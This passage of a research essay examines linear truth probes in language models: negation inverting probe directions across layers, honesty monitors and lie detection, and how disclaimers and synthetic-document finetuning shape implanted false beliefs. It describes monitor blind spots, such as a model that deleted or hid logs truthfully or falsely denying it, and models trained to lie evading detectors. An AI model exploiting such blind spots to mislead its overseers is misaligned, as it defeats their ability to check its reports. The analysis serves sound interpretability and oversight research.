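For affirmative statements this is $T(a^2 + b^2)$, which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is

$$w \cdot h = T(a^2 - b^2)$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the bracket is negative and every negated statement gets the wrong sign. The last column below uses $a = 1$ and $b = 2$.

| Statement | $T$ | $P$ | $TP$ | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
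| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | $(a, b)$ | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | $(-a, -b)$ | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | $(a, -b)$ | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | $(-a, b)$ | 3 |

The problem does not show up in affirmative data, because $T$ and $TP$ are the same for every affirmative statement. The probe makes no errors on these statements, however large $b$ is.

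The toy model also explains the other failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. If an affirmative statement has the vector $(aT, bT)$, its negation has $(-aT, bT)$. CCS requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, which a linear probe achieves by giving the two statements opposite scores. Only the first coordinate changes sign, so this requirement rules out the polarity-dependent direction and should lead CCS to the general one. But real vectors also encode whether the statement contains "not", which amounts to a third coordinate $cP$. This coordinate also changes sign, so a probe can satisfy CCS by detecting negation instead of truth.

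### Repairing the probe

Training on affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers removes the inversion. The average true vector is then halfway between $(a, b)$ and $(a, -b)$, which is $(a, 0)$, so the polarity-dependent part cancels out. If a fraction $q$ of the training statements are negated, and half of each kind are true, the score of a negated statement becomes

$$T\left[a^2 - (1 - 2q)\,b^2\right]$$

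With $b = 2a$, the sign is right only if more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so about 3% of their training statements were negated. Their neural network was more flexible than this linear probe, and its accuracy did rise after the addition. Still, their disappointing result is weak evidence of how well a balanced training set would have worked.

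Marks and Tegmark did train on balanced sets. Adding the negated statements about cities improved their probes' average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. It also made the direction more effective as an intervention. In LLaMA-2-13B, they shifted the vectors of false vocabulary statements along the direction of a probe that uses the difference between averages, then asked the model to label each statement true or false. Adding the negated statements raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the model treats a false statement just like a true one. When they instead made true statements look false, the effect rose from 0.90 to 0.97.

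These effects don't prove that the direction represents truth. The direction that separates likely from unlikely text classifies truth poorly, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. True statements about vocabulary are also much more probable than false ones, so a signal for either truth or probability could change the model's answer.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which learns the general direction from simple affirmative and negated statements. They then applied it to 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself lies after some introductory context. The reported accuracy is 82% in the conference abstract, 93.8% in the conference slides, and 95% in an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, which compares it with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS. All three TTPD figures are far better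 than guessing, on text quite unlike the training data.

A reader of the summary asked whether the general direction might also be a mixture that reverses under some other change, such as a switch to French. The reply was that this can't be ruled out, although the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation. The toy model shows why this is a serious concern. Let $Q$ be any property that is constant throughout the training data, and suppose the vector has a further coordinate $dTQ$. A probe trained on balanced polarity and $Q = +1$ gives statements with $Q = -1$ the score $T(a^2 - d^2)$, so it can invert just as before.

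Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements can reverse even without a negation cue. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

### How the balance shifts between layers

The toy model treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but they change as a statement passes through the network. The angle between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements shows which signal is stronger. These directions are $(a, b)$ and $(a, -b)$, and their cosine similarity is

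$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is −1 if only the polarity-dependent signal is present, 0 if the two signals are equally strong, and +1 if only the general signal is present. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned.

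In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer on affirmative statements about cities, using the vector at the final full stop, and tested each probe on the negated versions. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

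From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but on negated statements their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much truth-related variance each direction explains.

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction | Toy model's prediction for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
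| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | near chance |
| 16 | larger | smaller | correct |

If these shares are proportional to $a^2$ and $b^2$, then $b$ is about twice $a$ at layer 7, as in the example with Paris. The two shares add up to about half of the truth-related variance at that layer and two thirds at layer 12, so the toy model leaves out much of it, but it does predict the inversion and roughly where it ends.

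Bürger and colleagues made their measurements at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the computation in which one signal replaces the other, not a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

The early probes seem to read $TP$, or whether the city and the country belong together. They separate true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly, whereas a probe that read polarity would give all affirmative statements the same score. The paper's claim that the probes mainly capture "sentence polarity" is therefore misleading. A polarity-dependent truth direction is different from a negation direction, which would correspond to $P$ alone.

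The timing fits other studies of how the negation signal moves through the model. Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both found that the signal reaches the final position of Llama 3.1-8B around layer 14. The general truth direction overtakes the polarity-dependent one at the final full stop between layers 12 and 16. A natural explanation is that the model first looks up whether Paris belongs with France, and the final position can represent the truth of the whole statement only after the negation signal arrives there. However, the studies used different texts and positions, and nobody has tested the link by blocking the negation signal and checking whether the truth direction stays inverted.

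The change comes later in some models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a direction fitted to affirmative statements at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for the two polarities had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so in the toy model $b$ is about 1.56 times $a$ halfway through the network. The sum of the two directions, which cancels the polarity-dependent part, had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

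Vicidomini also subtracted the vectors of false statements from those of matching true ones, pooled the affirmative and negated cases, and looked for the direction along which these differences were largest. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and 0.157 with the general one. This matches the toy model, where the differences are $(2a, 2b)$ and $(2a, -2b)$ and extend further along the second axis when $b$ is larger than $a$. So a method that picks the strongest truth-related direction can choose the polarity-dependent one instead of the general one, even if its data contain many negated statements.

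Levinstein and Herrmann found partial inversion in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, which does not fit the layer-by-layer account because the general direction should have taken over much earlier. The model is from an earlier generation and may never have formed a strong general direction. Alternatively, late layers may mostly serve to predict the next token, and a probe there could pick up how expected the text was, which is also inversely related to truth in negated statements.

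### Larger models and unknown facts

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the model matters more than the probing method. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on the negated versions for none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-following version. With random model weights in place of the trained ones, AUCs were 0.50 to 0.58 even on affirmative statements, so the probes were not creating the truth direction themselves.

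Here "carried over" means only that the AUC was above 0.5, which is a low bar. The choice of layer may also explain part of the trend. Bao, Zhang and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals equally strong in the instruction-following version. One would expect mixed results at that layer, and the same model might have passed on every topic a few layers later. Separating the effect of capability from that of depth would require comparing models at every layer.

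All these experiments assume that the model represents every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The model has no basis for classifying this statement or its negation as true or false. In the toy model, such a statement would have $T = 0$ and a score of zero whatever its polarity, so a probe should give an uncertain result.

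In 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. TTPD did this too, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let it label a statement "neither" when its score was indecisive. Probes trained on all three kinds of statement did much better. The directions they learned for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that a lack of truth is not the same signal as falsehood.

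The comparison puts TTPD at a disadvantage because its training data had no invented statements. A standard classifier trained on them also performed much better at the last token, so much of the improvement probably comes from the extra category. TTPD's direction influenced the models' outputs, with a standardised effect of 0.41, close to the 0.44 of the best new probe. It may therefore capture a signal that the models use and still be an unreliable detector on new subjects.

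### What an honesty monitor needs

Denials are among the most important statements for an honesty monitor to classify correctly. Suppose a model has deleted log files and outputs "I did not delete the logs". This is a false negated statement, like "Paris is not in France". A probe with the inversion described above would give it a positive score and classify it as true. If the model had not deleted the logs, the probe would flag its honest denial as false.

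Overall accuracy can hide this error. If one statement in ten is negated, a probe that gets every negated statement wrong and all the others right is still 90% accurate. Developers need to report results for true and false statements of each polarity separately, and to train on enough negated statements for the polarity-dependent signal to cancel out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only "not" in their negated statements, so a probe that passes such a test could still fail on "never", "unable" or "I deny that", or on pairs such as "larger" and "smaller". Tests should include these too.

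Accuracy on affirmative statements is a poor guide to the right layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was nearly perfect from layer 4, well before the inversion ended, so the developer has to compare layers using held-out negated statements. The late inversion in Qwen2.5-1.5B shows that no single layer number works for every model. Later layers are safer in the 8B model, but the LLaMA 30B results are a reason not to choose the last layer by default.

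The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Adding only the question made little difference. A probe trained on isolated sentences may therefore pick up a different signal when the model is about to give a verdict. A probe that works on negation can still fail on harder statements. One trained to judge whether exactly two out of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

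### Why a truth probe is not a lie detector

Bürger and colleagues define lying as "knowingly outputting false statements". A truth probe covers only part of this definition, because it classifies statements without regard to who made them or why. It may classify a false sentence in a novel, a quotation or a list of common mistakes as false even though nobody is lying. Marks and Tegmark limit "truth" to the factual accuracy of statements, which excludes deceptive expressions of opinion, such as "I like that plan", and false answers that the user has asked for.

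Testing with negation alone can't show whether a model knowingly says something false. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might read in place of truth, including "commonly believed" and "easily verified online". These properties and their negations also satisfy the requirement behind CCS, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. Testing with "not" eliminates the probes that read $TP$, but a probe that reads popular opinion would pass. That probe would miss the case Burns and colleagues cared about most, in which a model repeats a misconception although it represents the truth.

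Information that a probe can read but the model never uses hardly counts as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can make perfect forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Steering experiments can test whether the model uses the information, but they can also mislead, since steering along the direction for likely text works too.

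A model can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026), some open models reliably misled others with statements that were not false. Negation makes this easy, because a model that moved the logs somewhere nobody will look can truthfully say "I did not delete the logs", and a perfect truth probe would classify the statement as true.

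Other kinds of dishonesty may have their own representations. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), truth directions range from general ones to ones that work only in a single domain. The training that turns a base model into an assistant moves the representation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) away from those of other kinds of dishonesty. Probes trained on factual truth then fail to detect sycophancy, but training on all the domains together still produces a direction that works across them.

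How a model came to lie also affects detection. *Did You Lie*, a set of tests for lie detectors, trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on internal vectors or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. The scenarios of Bürger and colleagues are the easier case, because the lies follow from the context in the prompt. The high accuracy in those scenarios is good evidence that the general truth direction still works in a new setting, but a model that learned to lie in training may not show the same internal signal.

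## Denials placed elsewhere in the document

A text can deny a claim without putting "not" in the sentence that makes it. For example, an article might assert throughout that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, under the heading "Everything in this article is false". There are three cases to distinguish:

- The denial is in the claim's own clause, as in "Bakers do not bake cakes at 450°F".
- A disclaimer is in the prompt, together with the claim, while the model answers.
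- A disclaimer is in a document that developers train the model on. When a user later asks about cakes, neither the article nor its heading is in the prompt.

When a denial is in the prompt, attention heads can bring in information from it as the model answers. Models mostly act on such denials, although the denied claim keeps some influence. A denial that appeared only in the training data can affect the answer only through the model's weights, and it has much less effect, at least when the claim is plausible.

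### Corrections in a prompt

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured how much influence a statement keeps after a correction. A typical prompt is "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence is "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" appears just as often but has nothing to do with the meeting. Let

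$$M = \log P(\text{Thursday}) - \log P(\text{Monday})$$

The pull of the withdrawn statement is then

$$R = M_{\text{corrected}} - M_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose $M$ is −5 in the control and −3.4 after the correction. The pull is 1.6, but "Monday" is still about 30 ($e^{3.4}$) times as probable as "Thursday".

Over 200 such prompts, the pull was between 0.6 and 2.3 in eight of nine models, so the withdrawn statement multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by roughly 2 to 10. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the withdrawn value. Ding writes that the other eight models "still prefer" that value, but this doesn't follow from $R$, which, like sensitivity, measures a shift between two prompts and not which answer the model prefers.

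The models did use the correction. When Ding blocked the final position's attention to the correcting sentence, the pull grew in all nine models. The withdrawn value usually influenced the answer indirectly, much as "not" does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, blocking only the final position's attention to the first statement did not shrink the pull, but blocking every later position's attention to that statement reduced the pull to 21% of its size. The value must have reached the answer through the words after the statement, including those of the correction. In Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, blocking only the final position's attention to the statement halved the pull.

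Labeling a claim as a mistake beforehand made little difference to what the claim's own words contributed. Ding took the claim's vectors from a prompt where "Mistake:" came before it and inserted them into the prompt where the correction came later. Across the eight models, between 72% and 108% of the claim's pull remained.

### Labels on sources

Some disclaimers address a source's reliability without establishing whether a particular claim is false. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four models could tell if a cited document was still in force, given the relevant texts and a record of which documents had been replaced. When the record lacked some replacements, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone, even when the record's entry read only, and truthfully, that no replacement was listed there.

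Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete largely restored three models' reliance on the texts and partly restored the fourth's. It also brought back their false alarms. An explicit warning about one part of the prompt changed how the models used that part, whereas cautious wording did not.

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found that false statements in the prompt lowered the accuracy of older models (ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca) more when the prompt attributed them to a more credible source.

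### Opposite day and fiction

A distant instruction can also reverse nearly all of a model's answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. They then gave it two examples, followed by the test questions. They also replayed two role-play conversations to the model, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it made spiritual claims about chakras. The table shows the model's accuracy on yes-no questions.

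| Questions about | Empty prompt (%) | Opposite day (%) | Consciousness role-play (%) | Chakra role-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Its consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A model that reversed every answer would score 1.0% on general facts, 10.0% on its identity and 13.6% on its consciousness. Gemma came fairly close to this on general facts but was not far from chance on consciousness. The instruction alone probably had less effect than these figures suggest. A probe that separated true from false answers in an empty prompt became much less reliable after the instruction, but its readings reversed only after the two examples.

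Lampinen and colleagues then trained a probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it would track factual truth and not just the answer the prompt called for. During the role-plays, its readings still reversed for questions about the topic of conversation but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The readings changed much less when the prompt contained a science-fiction story that the user had asked for. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect.

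The comparison suggests that the model does not treat clearly fictional claims as fact. But the stories and role-plays differ in more than framing, since the model itself produces the strange claims in the role-plays. The comparison also used only two stories. Presenting the same text with and without a fictional label would be a better test.

### How documents implant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training data contains false claims. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model plans types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens),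 mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They did this separately for 24 false claims in four groups:

- Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, such as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law".
- Subtle claims are technical errors that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Some claims concern recent events that the model could know about from its original training data.
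- Others concern events after that data ends.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" for the extent to which a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in its original training. To meet this definition, a model trained on the claim about cakes should not only repeat it but also use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven and account for the higher temperature when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. It should keep to the claim when a prompt warns that its recent training was false, when it has to find the error in a text, and when another model argues against the claim for four turns. A second language model judged which version of the facts each answer fitted, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

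For comparison, a model not trained on the documents received the most persuasive of 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim. It used the claim in many tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The model trained on the documents mostly kept to the claim, except for some of the egregious ones. In a test with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning had a negligible effect, and the model switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases.

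A claim in the prompt therefore affects a model differently from a claim in its weights, even when both initially produce the same answer. Training can narrow this gap. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that they would treat any new fact in such a tag as if they had learned it in training. The resulting models came close to models trained separately on each fact in some tests and fell short in others.

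### Marking the training documents as false

Slocum and colleagues then added disclaimers to the documents. The shortest was a sentence at the top stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models "believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The researchers also trained models on conversations in which either the user's message or the assistant's reply contained the disclaimer.

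In other versions, the text called the claim false but told the model to pretend it was true. The researchers removed this instruction before testing, so a model that still gave the false answer was no longer following a request.

| Marking in the training data | Format | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the text is false | Documents | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
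| Statement plus a list of the false parts | Documents | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
| Statement that the text is false | Conversations | Weaker belief | No effect |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | No belief | Weaker in one demanding test, but not prevented |
| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | No belief | No belief |

The demanding test presented full descriptions of the true and the false version and asked which was more likely.

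When Slocum and colleagues asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. Training on the same documents still made the models give the false answer later. So the disclaimer was not too obscure, and making it more conspicuous did not help.

General information about synthetic document finetuning did not reduce models' belief in the claims either. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method before training it on the false documents. In another, they put the blog post in the system prompt of a model they had already trained.

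The apparent source of the claim also made little difference. The results were about the same when the researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with well-known or invented ones, or removed them. Models used a source's credibility when it was in the prompt but apparently made little use of it in training, although these findings come from studies of different models and tasks.

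The instruction to pretend worked best when it was part of a conversation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that, in this case, the model learned the false answers as part of a role. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the result shows that training on a false claim doesn't always make a model give the false answer outside the training context.

### What probes read in implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model represents implanted claims the way it represents true statements. They trained a truth probe on the last-token vector in layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 ordinary questions with true and false answers, and then applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false.

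The same reversal occurred when the false claim was only in the system prompt, although that model often gave up the claim when challenged. A truth probe's reading is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will keep to an answer. The reversal also fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose probe readings changed during a role-play. An honesty monitor based on such a probe would not flag a false claim that training had implanted.

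In a more demanding test, probes could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that needed no implanting. They trained each probe on 59 of these facts and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents. The probes still missed all the false claims about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

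It is unclear what the successful probes detected. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find that one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The features for hypothetical scenarios could mean that the model still represents the claim as somewhat doubtful. But the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up this difference in style. These documents carried no disclaimers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a disclaimer would leave its own trace.

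### Corrections in the training data

A developer could also rewrite a false claim or add true statements elsewhere in the training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* with real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

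The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, three times each. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked the models 12 questions about the fires, 10 of which did not mention arson.

| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

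All three training sets also contained true passages about the police action, including the correct meaning of the number 183. These passages did not prevent the false answers, and it is unclear whether they made such answers less frequent, because no training set left the passages out. The same is true of the statements of date and scope that accompanied both the false and the corrected posts.

Rewriting the claim itself worked. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately. Models trained on passages about "arrests for arson" asserted such arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. When the passages described charges over alleged deliberately lit fires, none of the answers asserted arrests. The models often reproduced the qualification, which was part of the claim.

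The effect of true statements elsewhere seems to depend partly on how many there are. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen2.5 models on 465 true statements about each of several capitals, along with false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models preferred the false answer in 54.5% of direct comparisons when there were 500 false statements per capital, and in all of them when there were 1,000.

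Correcting a model after the false training restored its answers but not always its ability to use them. The test was a game in which the model answers seven yes-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule then uses the answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. In one experiment, the false training data had replaced all the true statements about the capitals. After further training on the true statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of the games, slightly below chance. A model with the same corrective training but no false training won 88.4%.

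The corrected model's yes-no answers had become almost uninformative. They led to the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the model was not simply reverting to the false answer. When the original training had kept the true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected model still won 82.7% of games, so the damage depends on how the false training was done.

Stating the truth in the prompt was a more immediate remedy. In the bushfire study, when the question explained the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts said that people had been arrested for arson. The models could use a correction in the prompt, even though they were still more likely to give the false account without it.

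There is less evidence about formal retractions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats an invalidated scientific claim. A single example can't show how common this is, and the model may have been trained on the original claim but not on the retraction.

### How far disclaimers fail to bind

Explicit warnings in a prompt often change the model's answer. Disclaimers in training documents are less effective, and they fail mainly when the claim is plausible. They weakened belief in egregious claims, and the instruction to pretend prevented belief altogether when it was part of a conversation.

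The results for claims about events after the original training data are weaker evidence that disclaimers fail than the results for claims about earlier events and subtle technical errors. For the later events, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and used the more predictable false version as the claim to implant. The model often favoured that version before it was trained on the documents, and a disclaimer could hardly remove a tendency that the documents had not created.

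The training data was also unusually repetitive. Each model was trained on 40,000 documents that supported one false claim from many angles, whereas an ordinary training set might contain a few articles with a fact-checker's warning. In these experiments, belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents increased belief in egregious claims. A disclaimer might offer more protection near the lower end of this range, where the model's answers have only begun to change.

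The experiments also don't directly compare a separate disclaimer with a "not" inside the claim. The rewritten bushfire posts come closest, but they replace one description with another without adding a negation. A direct test would train one model on "Bakers do not bake cakes at 450°F" and another on the affirmative sentence under a disclaimer, with the same number of documents and the same questions afterwards.

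## Why a nearby "not" binds and a distant disclaimer often does not

Even when a model can identify a document's disclaimer, training on that document still makes the model repeat the document's claims if they are plausible. The most likely explanation starts from what training rewards and has four premises, some better supported than others.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for endorsing it. | True by the definition of the training objective |
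| A "not" in the sentence changes the words to be predicted, while a disclaimer leaves the claim's own words as they were. | True of the text, but only for part of the sentence |
| The update that makes those words likelier also takes effect in contexts without the disclaimer. | Tested in related experiments, with mixed results; inferred for disclaimers |
| Later questions arrive without the disclaimer. | True by design in the main experiments |

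### The loss on an invented claim

Take the sentence "Ilse Varga won the Tarn Prize", in which the person and the prize are both invented. During training, the model pays a penalty for each token, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Treat each word as one token and let $D$ stand for "The next sentence is false". After the name, the loss on the claim is

$$L_{\text{disclaimer}} = -\log P(\text{won} \mid D, \text{Ilse Varga}) - \log P(\text{the} \mid D, \text{Ilse Varga won}) - \log P(\text{Tarn} \mid D, \text{Ilse Varga won the}) - \dots$$

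With a negation inside the sentence, it is

$$L_{\text{negation}} = -\log P(\text{did} \mid \text{Ilse Varga}) - \log P(\text{not} \mid \text{Ilse Varga did}) - \log P(\text{win} \mid \text{Ilse Varga did not}) - \dots$$

When a disclaimer comes before "Ilse Varga won", training still makes "won" more likely after "Ilse Varga", because the disclaimer is part of the context and "won" is the word to be predicted. When the text says "Ilse Varga did not win", the word to be predicted after her name is "did", so training makes "won" less likely there.

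If a training step of size $\eta$ acted directly on the logits, it would raise the logit of the correct token by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's probability, and lower the logit of every other token by $\eta$ times its own probability. Suppose the model initially gives "won" a probability of 2% in both cases. The sentence with the disclaimer then raises its logit by $0.98\eta$, and the negated sentence lowers it by $0.02\eta$. (Real training adjusts the weights, which changes many logits at once.)

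A disclaimer that comes after the claim should protect even less. Models like Llama attend only to earlier tokens, so $D$ would drop out of every term above, and the loss on the claim's words would be the same as with no disclaimer.

But changing the words protects only part of the sentence. The negated version also trains the model to produce "Tarn" soon after "Ilse Varga", in the context "did not win the". If learning spread freely from contexts with a disclaimer to contexts without one, it might equally spread from "did not win the" to "won the", and the denial would train the model to connect Varga with the prize. The explanation therefore depends on the further assumption that learning spreads less from contexts with a nearby "not" than from contexts with a disclaimer.

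### Does the update spread?

The spread is the weakest premise because the training loss does not require it. A model that predicted the claim only after the disclaimer would do just as well on the training text.

Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on the document, which gives the direction in which the weights would increase that loss fastest, and let $g_q$ be the same for the false answer to a later question. A small training step on the document changes the loss on the false answer by about

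$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_q \cdot g_d$$

The false answer becomes more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions. The premise is, in effect, that they do, even though the disclaimer appears in the document and not in the question.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes close to a direct test, since its models should believe a tagged fact only when the tag is present. Training on the tagged documents alone did not produce this behavior. With no tag in the prompt, the models still believed false facts at a rate of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at higher ones.

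The researchers then added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. Chat examples, including these, made up only 5.6% of the main training set. At the lowest learning rate, belief without the tag now stayed at the untrained model's level, but the higher rates still raised it.

The update tends to spread, but contrasting examples and a low learning rate can contain it. Documents with disclaimers usually lack this contrast because they don't show the model how to answer when the disclaimer is missing. The comparison is imperfect because the tag states the fact without calling it false. Some of the leak may also come from a general tendency to accept false claims.

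### Reliability tags

Models can learn from experience which texts to absorb. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B in two stages. The first stage included questions such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen", and separate definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag, a random string with no prior meaning. For 1,000 aliases, the definition had one tag and agreed with the answers. For another 1,000, it had a different tag and contradicted the answers, so believing it would only have made them harder to predict.

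The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the definition had the tag that had been reliable. The second stage had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this. The model used the content of the reliably tagged definitions more even though it had learned to predict both kinds equally well, with essentially identical training losses.

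This result supports the distinction between predicting a text and endorsing it. It also counts against a strong version of the spreading premise, because a label in the training text changed how much the update affected answers to later questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and show their sizes only in graphs. The gap was wider when they asked for the person's name than when they asked about the person's life. It first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

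The unreliable tag did not fully stop the model from absorbing definitions that the rest of its training data contradicted. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with such definitions than on aliases with no definition. In the second stage, when asked for names, it unexpectedly did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages.

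They considered several mechanisms. One is that the first stage aligns the gradient of a reliable definition with the gradients of the questions about it. They measured the cosine similarity between these gradients before the model had trained on the new definitions, and it was higher for the reliable tag. Another is that the model stores every definition and checks the tag when it answers. A linear probe's failure to recover the tag from the model's vectors during a question makes this less likely, at least with the standard word order.

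In a 2024 summary of the same work, Krasheninnikov argues that learning to read one tag as "is" and the other as "isn't" would explain how the model uses a tag in its prompt, but not why the tag changes what the model learns.

The paper also reports a small experiment with actual negation, which skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. Even a nearby "not" may therefore only partly protect a model from absorbing the negated claim during training. Prompts provide much stronger evidence that "not" binds.

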